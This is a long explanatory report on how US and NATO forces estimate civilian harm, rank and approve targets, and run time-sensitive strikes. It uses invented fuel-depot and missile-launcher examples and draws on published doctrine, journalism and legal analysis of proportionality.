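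Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed. He considered such statistics practical and necessary, given the differences he had seen between predicted and actual harm. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* recounts that the 2010 study and a 2018 follow-up, which Lewis also co-wrote, recommended that the military check its tools against real-world data. Checking would also be useful if the estimates are too high, since commanders may then be giving up lawful strikes unnecessarily.

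Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated strikes for the United Nations, went further. He told Defense Daily that the military never compared predicted deaths with actual ones, because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. He also recalled that planners in 2003 had used old census figures to estimate how many people were in an area. His first claim conflicts with the Pentagon's statement about routine updates, and no published figures show which is correct.

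Outside investigators have mostly tested the official record of civilian deaths rather than the estimates made before strikes. For *The Uncounted* (2017), in The New York Times Magazine, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. About one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, while the coalition's figures at the time implied about one in 157. The sites were not a random sample of the whole campaign, so the true rate may have been different, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain a roughly thirtyfold gap. Part of the reason may be that the coalition mostly looked for civilian deaths from the air. PBS reported that a Pentagon spokesman acknowledged during the campaign that the military could not say for sure that everyone killed by the bombing in Iraq and Syria had been a combatant.

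These findings don't show that the casualty formula is wrong, because some of the deaths may have come from strikes on the wrong building, where even a perfect formula would not have helped. Testing the formula would require the estimate for each strike and a reliable count of the dead, and no such dataset is public.

### The casualty cut-off value

For some years, American commanders also used a fixed number, the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. If the estimate of non-combatant casualties for a strike was above it, the commander had to ask a higher authority for approval.

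Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the air war against Islamic State, traced the idea to 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan. He told Defense Daily that a drone crew was watching the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer objected that four people near him might be civilians. Gersten believed they were bodyguards. The general in charge held fire and Omar got away. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance. According to Gersten, the main purpose was to give commanders an answer for the lawyers.

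The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003 and zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explained that zero meant a strike had no chance of killing civilians. It reported in April that commanders had been given more latitude, but Defense Daily dates the change to the end of 2016.

The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its method in 2018 because, a spokesman said, it had not found such values "effective or useful". Critics of the decision thought the cut-off had forced commanders to discuss civilians. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, argued that there was strong evidence of less civilian harm where the cut-off was low. But David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cut-off of zero went far beyond what the law required and lengthened the war, giving Islamic State time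 to commit more atrocities. Garlasco objected that a cut-off is of little use if nobody can trust the estimate.

### Does the number make the decision?

The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the decision will not "be determined solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". French doctrine (CICDE, 2014) likewise presents the estimation method as an aid to decision and not a restrictive framework.

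The little evidence from practice suggests that commanders did not decide whether to strike by the cut-off alone. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and said Austin told him to use his own judgment "100 times out of 100". If that is right, going over the limit led to a call but did not stop the strike. This is the recollection of one officer who disliked the cut-off, so it can't show how often other commanders held back or never asked.

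The cut-off probably had more influence on strikes with estimates below it. Under the 2015 method, an estimate at or below the cut-off was rated "5 Low", and the strike did not have to go to a higher authority on that ground. "Low" meant only that the estimate did not exceed the cut-off. With a cut-off of 15, a daytime attack on the depot would be rated low even though the staff expected 13 civilian casualties.

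Those 13 casualties might be excessive if the brigades could get fuel elsewhere the next day, but might not be if losing the depot would halt an offensive. The formula gives the same estimate in both cases because it leaves out military advantage, which the law requires the commander to weigh against the harm. Although the cut-off was dropped, commanders must still refer a strike upwards when the expected harm exceeds the criteria set for their region. Below those criteria, the commander with authority to approve the attack has to decide whether destroying the pumps justifies the expected harm.

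## Who ranks the targets and approves the strikes?

After the fuel depot is accepted as a valid target, a component commander still has to nominate it, a staff has to rank it against the other nominations, and the joint force commander has to approve the ranking before a weapon is assigned to it. Some targets on an approved list also need a separate decision from a more senior officer or a political leader.

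### Merging the nominations

Suppose the land commander wants the depot destroyed but has no weapon that can reach it. The land staff puts it on a *target nomination list*, a list of the valid targets that one organization wants attacked in a set period, often one day of air operations. The other components send their own lists, and national agencies and the joint commander's staff can too.

In American practice, the air component normally merges target nominations into the draft joint prioritized target list, working with liaison officers from the other components. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow the joint commander to keep this job. Giving it to the air component is convenient because its aircraft will attack most of the targets, but one of the competing staffs then drafts the ranking for all of them. NATO uses a series of working groups, and the United States formally recommended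 in 2021 that the alliance copy the American method.

The ranking is supposed to follow the commander's objectives. The depot would rank high if the main aim that week were to halt the two armoured brigades, and lower if the main aim were to protect a port from missiles.

### The cut line

A draft list often contains more targets than the force can attack in the period, so the staff draws a *cut line* where it expects weapons and aircraft to run out. In this invented example, the air component has 12 suitable bombs.

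| Rank | Target | Bombs needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missile store | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Railway bridge | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | Fuel depot | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | Air defence radar | 1 | 13 |
| 5 | Vehicle workshop | 3 | 16 |

The line falls just below the depot because of the earlier decision to accept a 0.8 chance of wrecking the pumps. A 0.9 chance would take three bombs, which would push the depot below the line without anyone changing its rank.

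The line also moves with the *air apportionment*, the commander's division of the air effort among missions. If more aircraft go to protecting troops, fewer are left to strike targets on the list. The Joint Chiefs call the line an estimate that does not guarantee that targets above it will be attacked or that targets below it will be spared.

Rank doesn't determine the order of attack either. If the radar can guide missiles against the bombers, planners may have to destroy it first, even though it ranks fourth and falls below the line. They could use a bomb assigned to the bridge or blind the radar another way. For this reason, the Joint Chiefs tell commanders to give guidance on sequence separately from priority.

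Planners must also allow for aircraft that never arrive because of enemy defences, bad weather or mechanical failure. If one aircraft carries both bombs meant for the depot and has a 0.9 chance of arriving, the chance of success falls from 0.81 to about 0.73. Putting the bombs on separate aircraft, each with an independent 0.9 chance of arriving, would raise it to about 0.76 but would use a second aircraft.

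### The coordination board

The components settle most disagreements directly. They take the rest to the Joint Targeting Coordination Board, where the land commander's representative might argue that a depot matters more than a bridge. In the American system, the deputy commander, the head of operations or a component commander normally chairs the board. Its members come from the components and the joint staff, and allies and outside agencies attend as needed.

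The board may also hear a reason to leave a target alone. If analysts are learning the brigades' movements from the depot's radio, bombing the depot would end that source. The Joint Chiefs want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise such concerns, especially if much time has passed since validation.

The board spends much of its time on matters other than individual targets. The Joint Chiefs' sample agenda has five items: progress over the last day, the commander's guidance for the next three days, the components' plans, the use of weapons and surveillance, and the target list. The Joint Chiefs also warn the board against getting too involved in tactical decisions.

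The commander can approve the draft list, with or without changes, or refuse it, and may delegate this decision. If the air planners have no means of attacking the depot, they must tell the land commander, who can seek another method, accept a smaller effect or proceed without one. The land commander can also ask the joint commander to change the priorities.

In NATO doctrine, the approved list is a formal order to the components to engage the targets on it. The staff divides it into a separate list for each component, so a component commander may receive targets that another component nominated.

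### From the list to the aircraft

Air planners turn the approved list into a master air attack plan, which matches aircraft and weapons to targets and arranges support such as refuelling. They use this plan to produce the *air tasking order*, which tells units which missions to fly and goes out with instructions on airspace and procedures. Each unit then plans its own route, timing and attack.

According to the Joint Chiefs, an air headquarters usually works on at least five of these orders at once. While crews fly today's, staff are writing tomorrow's, choosing targets for the day after, preparing guidance for later days and assessing an earlier order. The commander may therefore approve the depot as a target two days before the attack. In that time, the brigades could move their fuel or families could take shelter there.

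The Joint Chiefs therefore call for checks during execution that a planned target still serves the objectives, that its location is accurate, and that the attack won't interfere with other friendly operations. A headquarters is better placed than a pilot to make the first and third checks. The crew may be the last people able to notice a bus beside the pump house, but if they drop satellite-guided bombs through cloud, they may not see the depot at all.

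NATO requires component commanders to pass down only validated and approved targets, but says lower commanders still have their own legal responsibilities. The unit planners therefore need to know why the depot is on the list, and the Joint Chiefs recommend giving them the reasoning. If their order contains only coordinates and a time, they can confirm that the bombs will fall in the right place but not that the reason for the attack still holds.

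### Authority to engage one target

*Target engagement authority* is a commander's power to approve an attack on a target. In NATO, a holder who has permission to delegate this authority further may do so after considering the kind of target, the risk, the weapon and the likely civilian harm. The targeting annex of the operation plan records who holds the authority.

Approving the target list and approving an attack are separate decisions, though the same commander may make both for an ordinary target. If a target such as the depot exceeds the joint commander's authority, putting it on the list doesn't allow the commander to approve the attack, and NATO requires the target to go up the chain of command for approval.

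Expected civilian harm is one of the main limits on strike approval. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political council, authorizes a level of collateral damage for each operation. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who heads NATO's military operations, passes this authority to the joint commander but may keep part of it. If allowed, the joint commander can then delegate authority for lower levels of damage to the components.

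Suppose the air component commander may approve strikes with up to 5 expected civilian casualties and the joint commander up to 15. The depot's estimates were 13 by day and 20 by night, so the joint commander could approve the daytime attack, but the night attack would need approval from a higher authority. A staff in a hurry would then have good reason to prefer the daytime attack, when fewer people are in the flats, but also an incentive not to question population figures that keep the estimate under 15.

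Staying within the permitted level does not make the 13 casualties lawful. NATO leaves that judgment to the commander, target by target.

### Sensitive targets and national vetoes

In the American system, regional commanders normally set the criteria for a "sensitive" target in their plans, orders or rules of engagement. The Joint Chiefs say a target can be sensitive because striking it risks civilian casualties, diplomatic trouble, contaminated water, chemical or nuclear hazards, or hostile public opinion. For such a target, the operations staff starts the *sensitive target approval and review* process, which takes the case to the secretary of defense or the president.

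"Time-sensitive" is a separate label from "sensitive" and applies to dangerous or fleeting targets that the commander wants attacked at once. A missile site with a high estimate of civilian harm could be both. The review for sensitive targets would then delay an attack that the commander considers urgent, unless political leaders had made the decision beforehand.

In NATO's own review, a targeting board at the Supreme Allied Commander's headquarters first examines the case and may send it back for more work. A second board presents it to the Supreme Allied Commander, who can approve it, reject it or refer it to the Council. If a higher authority has restricted the target, only that authority can lift the restriction.

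Member governments can run separate reviews of targets they consider sensitive, even if NATO does not. An American aircraft on a NATO mission might therefore need clearance through both systems. NATO asks governments to disclose such targets well in advance so that planners can allow for the delay.

Governments also set *national caveats*, which limit what their forces may do in a coalition. A country's representative at the headquarters can veto that country's part in an attack, and refers cases beyond the representative's authority to the capital. NATO's 2021 manual stopped using the term "red card holder" for this person but kept the veto power.

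A country can veto its own participation in a strike, but another ally may still carry it out. If one ally forbids its pilots to attack where any civilian casualties are expected, the commander can assign the target to an ally with a looser rule. Such a caveat is more likely to prevent the strike when no other country has a suitable weapon or an available aircraft. A country hosting the operation has broader authority, because NATO requires its consent to targeting on its territory.

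### The lawyer's advice

A legal adviser has no such veto, but the Joint Chiefs want the adviser to review the choice of targets and the forces assigned to them, and to be immediately available throughout. NATO expects its lawyers to take part from the beginning and to ask for more intelligence if they need it.

The lawyer might advise that 13 civilian casualties would be excessive because the brigades can refuel elsewhere the next day. The commander would still have the authority to approve the attack, but would have to answer for it, and in a NATO operation the advice would be on record. If the lawyer finds the attack lawful, the commander may still reject it, for instance to keep the fuel for friendly troops.

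In practice, advice can come close to deciding whether a strike goes ahead. On the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, the decision to strike Mullah Omar belonged to the general in charge, who reportedly held fire because a military lawyer objected.

### How closely can anyone look at a long list?

Neither manual sets a minimum time for considering each target. A board that spent 20 minutes on a list of 120 targets would have ten seconds for each. If it argued over five of them for three minutes each, it would have five minutes left for the other 115, or less than three seconds each.

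Analysts, weaponeers and lawyers may have spent days on a target beforehand, but the more senior the reviewer, the less of that work they see. The Joint Chiefs have component staff condense each target's folder into a brief, and the joint commander normally hears a summary of the resulting plan. A doubt recorded in the folder reaches the person who approves the list only if both the brief and the summary include it.

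A long target list is also likely to contain an error even when the staff is right about almost every target, and one error can send aircraft to the wrong building. For example, if each target independently has a 99 percent chance of being what its folder describes, a list of 120 has about a 70 percent chance of containing at least one mistake. These figures are invented, and real errors may cluster because targets share a source.

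*Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018), a practice paper from the Joint Staff's training directorate (J7), warns that senior staffs can fixate on single targets and lose sight of the wider operation. It quotes a task force operations chief who wanted subordinates to do more of the work, because a centralized approach can "lead to overdevelopment of targets" and cause missed opportunities.

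In the paper's example, from the war against Islamic State, the task force's intelligence chief asked in 2015 for detailed studies of three of the group's systems that the command considered critical. The studies took a lot of labour, but Joint Staff J7 credits the attacks that followed, along with ground manoeuvre, with the group's rapid defeat in key areas. The example supports studying systems before picking targets, though it doesn't show how often the targets were correctly identified. A commander who leaves that work to others relies more heavily on them to get it right.

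Several reviews missed the error in Belgrade, which shows that the number of reviews is a poor measure of scrutiny. In Minab, the strikes that destroyed the school also hit buildings inside the naval base, and the Pentagon has not said whether the school was a separate target or one of many aimpoints within a single target, the base. If it was an aimpoint, a board could have approved the strike without the school being listed separately on the target list.

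The rules for referring strikes to a higher commander depend on the estimate of civilian harm. If the staff has mistaken a school for a naval building, that estimate leaves out the children inside. The strike may then look safe enough for a junior commander to approve, so the referral rules may not catch the mistake either.

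## What happens when a target must be struck within minutes or hours?

Staffs can spend days on the fuel depot because it will not move, but a mobile missile launcher may come out of hiding, fire and drive away in less than half an hour. To attack it in that time, US forces follow six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air force officers call this sequence the *kill chain*. NATO adds an "exploit" step before "assess". These steps take place in the fifth phase of the joint targeting cycle, mission planning and force execution.

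The US Army, Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force share a manual of detailed procedures, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), but restrict its distribution. The public manuals describe each step and the judgments it requires.

Suppose a surveillance drone's radar picks up a long vehicle leaving a wood at 10:00. The intelligence staff knows the enemy has mobile launchers but has no plan for attacking this vehicle. If it is a launcher, the staff expects its crew to fire and leave by 10:25.

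### Find and fix: what is it, and where?

An analyst watching the radar has to judge whether the vehicle deserves a closer look. So far the analyst knows only its size, its movement and that it appeared where the intelligence staff thought launchers might hide. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call such a detection an *emerging target*. The staff can discard it, keep watching it, pass it to the planners for a later strike, or treat it as a potential target that needs quick action. If it turns out to be protected, they can add it to the no-strike list. The find step ends when someone nominates the vehicle for further investigation.

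The U.S. Air Force tells commanders to have an idea of what sensors may detect before sending them out. Expecting certain targets makes the search quicker, but an analyst who expects launchers may also be more likely to mistake an ambiguous-looking truck for one.

In the fix step, the staff points more sensors at the vehicle to learn what it is, exactly where it is, and how long it will stay exposed. This may mean taking a drone away from other work. Officers in the combat operations division, the part of the air headquarters that runs the current day's missions, can often make that decision, but the air component commander may have to.

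This step includes *positive identification*, which gives reasonable certainty that the vehicle is a valid military objective. The drone's camera might distinguish the vehicle from a fuel tanker of the same length by showing a missile on its back and a crew lowering stabilizing legs. NATO lets the joint commander set the minimum evidence required for time-sensitive targets, so one clear video might be enough in one operation, while another operation might require a second source.

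A satellite-guided bomb also needs precise coordinates, which certified specialists have to measure. NATO could not do this itself in 2021 and relied on its members. The fix step ends when the staff has identified the launcher, located it accurately enough for an attack and estimated the time left. In the example, that happens at 10:06.

### Track: is it still the same vehicle?

A sensor operator now keeps the launcher in view. Tracking continues through the remaining steps until someone has determined whether the attack had the desired effect. The operator judges whether the vehicle is still the same one and, under NATO doctrine, also gathers information on the movements of nearby civilians.

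Losing sight of the launcher even briefly can undo the earlier work. If cloud hides it for three minutes while it drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 2 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 12.6 square kilometres. A long vehicle found in that area may be the launcher or a tanker. The staff would probably have to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step.

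Analysts can also work backwards through recorded sensor data to see where a vehicle came from. The U.S. Air Force says this was especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. Tracing the launcher this way might reveal a hiding place with several more launchers inside.

### Target: several days' work in a few minutes

In the fourth step, confusingly also called "target", the staff does in minutes what boards, planners and commanders did for the depot in phases 2 to 4. The times in the table are also invented.

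| Job | Where it falls in the planned cycle | What it means for the launcher | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Phase 2 | Operations staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement | 2 |
| Choice of aircraft | Phase 4 | Duty officers find an aircraft and check that its route and attack are clear of friendly forces | 3 |
| Weaponeering | Phase 3 | A specialist judges whether the bombs already on that aircraft will do | 3 |
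| Collateral damage estimation | Phase 3 | An analyst estimates the danger to a farmhouse nearby | 4 |
| Approval | Phase 4 | The officer with target engagement authority decides | 2 |

These jobs would take 14 minutes if people did them one after another. The order to the crew and the flight to the launcher take another seven, so the bombs would fall at 10:27, two minutes too late. If the first four jobs started at once, the longest would take four minutes and approval two more, so the bombs would fall at 10:19.

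Both manuals allow for work in parallel, but some of the jobs depend on others. The specialist can't assess the bombs until someone has picked the aircraft, and the danger to the farmhouse depends on the bomb. If each of those three people waits for the one before, the step takes 12 minutes even with validation going on at the same time, and the bombs fall at 10:25. To save time, the analyst could base the first estimate on the bomb that most aircraft are carrying that day and redo it if the choice changes. Or the duty officers could send the aircraft towards the launcher before anyone has approved the attack. The aircraft would arrive at about 10:16 and, with approval at 10:18, could attack at 10:19. This saves about six minutes without hurrying anybody's judgment.

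If the aircraft sent to strike the launcher was already on its way to the railway bridge that ranked second on the approved list, someone has to judge that the launcher matters more. The U.S. Air Force says that staffs should divert aircraft only when the commander gives the new target a higher priority than the planned one. If the missile might carry a chemical warhead, the staff must also estimate the effects of a release.

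The step ends with a decision on whether to attack. If the joint commander has delegated engagement authority to the air component commander, that commander may delegate it further, to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of the combat operations division. The Joint Chiefs want the authority to rest with the command post that has the best information and can speak directly to the crew.

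### Engage, exploit and assess

The air headquarters, or a controller acting for it, sends the order to the crew. The Joint Chiefs require that the crew receive and understand it, which matters when someone is reading out a location over a poor radio link.

The attack also requires prior *combat identification*, which the Joint Chiefs define as characterizing detected objects accurately enough to support an engagement decision. At the U.S. Air Force's three levels of combat identification, people establish whether an object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle or aircraft it is, and then, where possible, what its operators intend to do. Combat identification overlaps with positive identification but covers more than the launcher, since a friendly patrol may have moved in beside it after the fix.

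Combat identification continues during the attack. The crew and the controller watch for any change that could affect the decision, such as a tractor pulling up at 10:18. With an ordinary bomb, their last real chance to stop is the moment of release. Some newer weapons can take instructions in flight. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017), an article by an American F-15E weapons officer, cites the Tomahawk missile that the US Navy fielded in 2004 as an example. People can reconsider the target after launching such a weapon, as long as the link to it works and somebody is still watching.

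In NATO's exploit step, the staff uses any opening that the attack creates. For example, other launcher crews might start using their radios after the strike and give away their positions. NATO wants staffs to plan for such openings in advance.

In the assess step, the staff studies the drone's video to see whether the bombs hit and makes a first estimate of the damage. This early information is normally not enough to justify a second attack. But after a confirmed miss, a commander may authorize one if the target's priority and the supply of weapons allow it. A fuller assessment follows in the sixth phase of the cycle.

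### What the staff gives up for speed

An air headquarters normally takes 72 to 96 hours to develop a day's air tasking order. The U.S. Air Force's own list of dynamic targeting's limitations shows that the faster process also loses some of the substance, although the service maintains that only the timing differs. Specialists may have less time to consider the fuze setting or the direction of attack, both of which can determine whether fragments reach a nearby farmhouse. The nearest aircraft may carry a poorly suited bomb, and its crew may fly without the jamming and other support that a planned mission would have had. Two units may also attack the same target because neither knows about the other.

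The staff also knows less about such targets, as doctrine acknowledges, but the commander's legal duties are the same. The staff may have days of observations of the housing block beside the depot but only 15 minutes of video of the farmhouse, and seeing nobody outside in that time is weak evidence that the house is empty.

Fewer people may also be involved. The Joint Chiefs note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may be able to carry out every step, with much shorter coordination and approval. In a two-seat fighter, the two crew members might spot the launcher, identify it, choose the bomb and judge the danger to the farmhouse. This avoids the delays and misunderstandings of passing information between headquarters. But if they mistake a tanker for a launcher, no one with a different view of the vehicle is there to object.

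Benitez describes an armed drone working with a ground station and an officer who holds engagement authority, so several people may take part even though one aircraft does all the finding and shooting.

Some in the US Air Force want the crew to do more of the work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sensor to Trigger in One Challenging Step* reports General Hawk Carlisle's hope of combining data from every sensor and giving it directly to the crew, so that "they become the decision-makers". The Mitchell Institute's *Scale, Scope, Speed, Survivability* (2023), a paper from an American air-power think tank, calls for more F-35 fighters and B-21 bombers because they can complete the sequence alone when an enemy jams communications. This is a serious military argument, since a crew that can't reach headquarters would otherwise have to let the launcher go. But the crew would also be least able to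 get a second opinion in the kind of war where the pressure to shoot was greatest.

Planned targets pass through the same steps, but fewer decisions remain. The crew sent against the depot still has to find it, confirm that it is the right place and look for changes. The headquarters still checks that the attack serves its purpose. But the target has already been validated and approved, and the weapon chosen. According to the U.S. Air Force, the crew normally has authority to engage a planned target by then. The crew sent against the launcher may instead have to wait for clearance from someone on the ground or in a command aircraft. For an on-call target, the fix step supplies the missing location.

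### How fast have dynamic strikes been?

The modern effort to speed up the sequence grew out of failures in combat. In the 1991 Gulf War, American pilots could not destroy Iraq's mobile Scud launchers before they fired, because finding a launcher took longer than the Iraqis needed to shoot and leave. Marzolf concludes in *Time-Critical Targeting* that the kill chain in that war and in the 1999 air war over Kosovo was too slow for targets that appear briefly and hide again.

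General John Jumper, later the Air Force's chief of staff, responded in about 2000 by calling for strikes in "single-digit minutes". Benitez recalls that until then officers had considered under an hour good, thought under half an hour also took luck, and described under ten minutes as "gotta be crazy".

The published times are hard to compare because they measure different things. The times below come from Benitez and two Air & Space Forces Magazine articles, *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003) and *From Sensor to Shooter*.

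| Case | Time | What the clock measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo air war, 1999 | 14 days on average | Approval of each target, with more than a dozen countries voting | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Jumper's goal | 10 minutes or less | From a sensor spotting the target to a shooter locking on to it | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Training flight, directions by voice | About 10 minutes | Until the pilots had located the target | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
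| Training flight, directions by data link | Under 1 minute | Until the pilots had seen the target and attacked | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| Baghdad, 7 April 2003 | About 12 minutes | From redirecting a B-1 bomber to impact | Benitez |
| The same strike | About 1 hour | From the supposed sighting of Saddam Hussein to impact | Benitez |

The 14 days had little to do with fleeting targets, and no one could have attacked a launcher that way. The training flights, which took place shortly after the Kosovo war, show how much time a data link can save in describing a place to a pilot. But the evidence is one officer's account of two flights, and the exercise did not test how long anyone needed to decide whether the target was valid.

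In Baghdad, about 48 of the 60 minutes had passed before anyone redirected the bomber. The 12-minute figure excludes those minutes, but Jumper's measure would have included them. The strike also failed to kill Saddam, whom American troops captured that December. The crew reached the right coordinates quickly, but they depended on a report about who was there.

Benitez wrote that responses in under ten minutes were routine by 2017. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes American forces completing the sequence "in a matter of minutes" in Afghanistan, Iraq and similar wars. Neither source gives an average or the number of attempts that took longer. Both accounts concern wars in which the enemy could do little to disrupt the sequence and American aircraft could wait overhead.

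Faster staff work cannot shorten the time an aircraft or missile needs to reach its target. Major General Daniel Leaf, who flew on both training flights, pointed out in 2003 that data links will not produce a nine-minute strike if the aircraft is 20 minutes away. Strong air defences add to the delay by forcing aircraft to fire from far off. Benitez calculated that a cruise missile flying at the speed of sound takes 20 minutes to cover 200 miles. That is twice Jumper's limit, even without counting time for the decision, and the launcher could be gone before the missile arrived.

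The 2026 war with Iran shows how access to airspace changes targeting. On the fourth day, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that US forces were shifting from large planned strikes with long-range weapons to precision strikes from directly over Iran (TWZ, *Strikes hobble Iranian missile threat as concerns over interceptor stockpile mount*, 2026). Six days later, US Central Command released video of attacks on launchers hidden under trees and bridges (Hilotin, *Iranian ballistic missile launchers taken out in US strikes*, 2026). Neither account gives the time from detection to strike. There seems to be no public figure newer than the claims of the 2010s, so it is hard to say how much time better sensors and AI software have saved since then.

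Officers who wanted faster strikes often blamed the approval process as much as the equipment. Leaf said the process needed as much emphasis as the technology. In a National Academies workshop summary, Jumper later complained of a kill chain that moved at the speed of "ownership negotiations" between organizations. Benitez proposed dropping the target step. He argued that approval should be a condition outside the sequence because it depends on the rules of engagement and on who holds authority. He also argued that forces could launch a weapon first and get permission to strike while it was on its way.

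His proposal would save time for the same reason that sending the aircraft early does in the launcher example. But besides approval, the target step requires someone to validate the launcher and estimate the danger to the farmhouse. If the missile is already in the air, they have to finish both within its flight time.

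## How much of a dynamic strike is decided in advance?

By the time the drone's radar picks up the missile launcher at 10:00, senior officers have already made many of the decisions that will govern an attack on it, though nobody has approved one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that phases 1 to 4 of the targeting cycle produce the commander's guidance "for all targeting, whether deliberate or dynamic". For time-sensitive targets, they want staffs to do "as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance".

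### What leaders settle beforehand

In NATO, the North Atlantic Council sets the outer political limit by approving *target sets*, which are broad groups such as missiles, air defences or the petroleum industry. The joint commander may designate time-sensitive targets only within these sets. If a dangerous new kind of target turns up outside them, the request has to go through the Supreme Allied Commander to the Council, which is unlikely to answer in time. Approving a set also decides little about any individual object, because NATO's sets do not separate military from civilian facilities, so the petroleum set could cover both an army fuel depot and a village petrol station.

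Within these limits, the joint commander decides which targets come first, what evidence must identify them, how much collateral damage is acceptable and who may approve an attack. Forces must also leave alone the places on the no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs also want commanders to explain how much risk they will tolerate, so that officers on the scene can act when there is no time to ask. In a major war, a commander might accept more danger to civilians and friendly troops in order to destroy a chemical weapon quickly, whereas a limited operation might call for slower coordination. A commander can also decide beforehand that some threats are urgent enough to risk two units attacking the same target.

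The Joint Chiefs write that time-sensitive targets "must be fully anticipated and planned in advance". That seems too strong, since they also describe such targets as normally known but not located. If planners don't know where a launcher will appear, they can't know whether it will be next to a farmhouse.

### One row of NATO's matrix

NATO staffs put much of this guidance into a *time-sensitive target matrix*, with one row for each kind of target. The middle column below comes from NATO's published sample, in the row for a loaded Scud, a ballistic missile. The right-hand column applies that row to the launcher found at 10:00.

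| Question | Answer in the sample row | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| How urgent is it? | Third priority, but ahead of all planned targets | Whether a higher-priority target needs the same aircraft |
| What is the target? | A loaded Scud launcher | Whether this vehicle is one, and is loaded |
| What is the aim? | Destroy or detain (presumably the crew) | Which is practicable |
| Who may approve? | The joint commander | Whether to approve this attack |
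| Which rule of engagement applies? | Rule 231 | Whether the facts fit it |
| What is the risk to friendly forces? | High | Whether any are nearby now |
| What collateral damage level is authorized? | Level 5 | Who is in the farmhouse, and whether the harm would be excessive |
| Who helps identify it? | Intelligence and operations staff | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| What are the conditions? | If it is in range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, attack immediately with any available means | Whether it is in range, and what counts as "key" |

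NATO advises delegating approval to the lowest practical level, and in the same sample a component commander may approve attacks on dangerous air defence missiles. But the joint commander keeps authority over Scud launchers. If the staff took eight extra minutes to reach the joint commander, bombs due at 10:19 would fall at 10:27, after the launcher's expected departure. The staff would do better to call as soon as they had identified the launcher.

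The row also covers only loaded launchers, so it no longer applies if the crew fires at 10:15. The launcher is still military equipment and the crew may reload it, but the instruction to attack it ahead of every planned target has lapsed. Somebody must then decide whether to continue the attack or send the aircraft back to the railway bridge.

Level 5 is presumably the casualty analysis in the five-level estimation method. The row contains no casualty figure, so unless other guidance sets a limit, the commander must decide whether, say, four expected deaths in the farmhouse would be acceptable.

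### Target selection standards

Planners can also turn a judgment into a rule that a duty officer can apply in seconds. NATO calls these rules *target selection standards*. They cover how accurately a sensor must locate a target, how recent the information must be, how large the target must be and whether it may be moving.

In this invented example, planners expect a launcher to stay in one place for 20 minutes. Approval takes six minutes and a ground-launched rocket takes four to arrive, so the planners accept reports of a stationary launcher that are up to ten minutes old. They exclude moving launchers because one travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 110 metres in ten seconds, and the rocket is effective only within 100 metres of where it lands.

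An officer with a nine-minute-old report then only has to check its age against the ten-minute limit. But the limit works only if the sensor saw the launcher as soon as it stopped. If the launcher had already been there for five minutes, the report would be usable for only five. The officer may not know this, and so may follow the rule correctly and still send a rocket to an empty field.

These criteria mainly test whether a force can hit something. A parked fuel tanker of the right length could meet all of them, so someone must still identify the vehicle. Limits on the age of information also need to cover the right information. In Minab, the apparent mistake was about how the school was used, so newer coordinates would not have corrected it.

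### Does the approving officer make a new judgment?

One view is that whoever approves the attack merely applies the joint commander's earlier decision that forces should destroy loaded launchers within range of friendly troops. Deciding in advance gives the joint commander time to consult lawyers and consider the whole campaign, and it makes two duty officers on different nights more likely to treat similar launchers alike.

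Burak Oktenli makes a broader case for early judgment in *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. His model is the American attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners chose the targets, weapons and number of bombs before the crews took off. He wants people to exercise judgment "deliberately, with full information, under no time pressure".

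Oktenli concedes that those sites were few, fixed and under observation for years. He also distinguishes a scripted attack from *pre-delegated authority*, which gives a commander on the spot discretion to act within limits set beforehand. An attack on the launcher would depend on pre-delegated authority if the joint commander had let someone else approve it. The joint commander would have decided in advance who could approve the attack and within what limits, but could not have assessed the launcher itself because nobody had found it yet.

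The opposing view is that each strike requires a new judgment, because distinction and proportionality depend on the facts at the time. Both manuals require legal checks before each strike, which supports this view. Under NATO doctrine, a commander may accept higher risk for an urgent target only if the attack remains lawful.

An attack on one target that fits the sample row could be proportionate while an attack on another is excessive, even if the expected civilian harm is the same. For example, two loaded launchers might each be within range of a port and beside a farmhouse with four people inside. One crew is raising its missile to fire, while the other launcher has broken down and will take engineers two days to repair. Attacking the second launcher at once would bring a much smaller military advantage, and waiting might allow the family to leave.

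The view that each strike needs a new judgment therefore describes the law better. A commander can rule out an attack in advance, for instance by forbidding strikes above a certain level of expected harm, but can't make a future attack lawful by approving a category of target. The other view does describe the pressure on the people deciding, who may need a strong reason to say no when they have an order to attack "immediately" and two minutes to decide.

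### Loose and outdated guidance

Advance decisions also help only if they are clear and fit the war. Joint Staff J7 found that commander's guidance can be one of the least emphasized parts of targeting, and that without clear direction analysts develop targets according to what they think is important. In a dynamic strike, vague priorities would leave the duty officer to decide whether the launcher matters more than the bridge. Some commanders want broad guidance. Joint Staff J7 quotes a senior officer who accepted its "inherent risks" for the sake of speed, partly with social media in mind.

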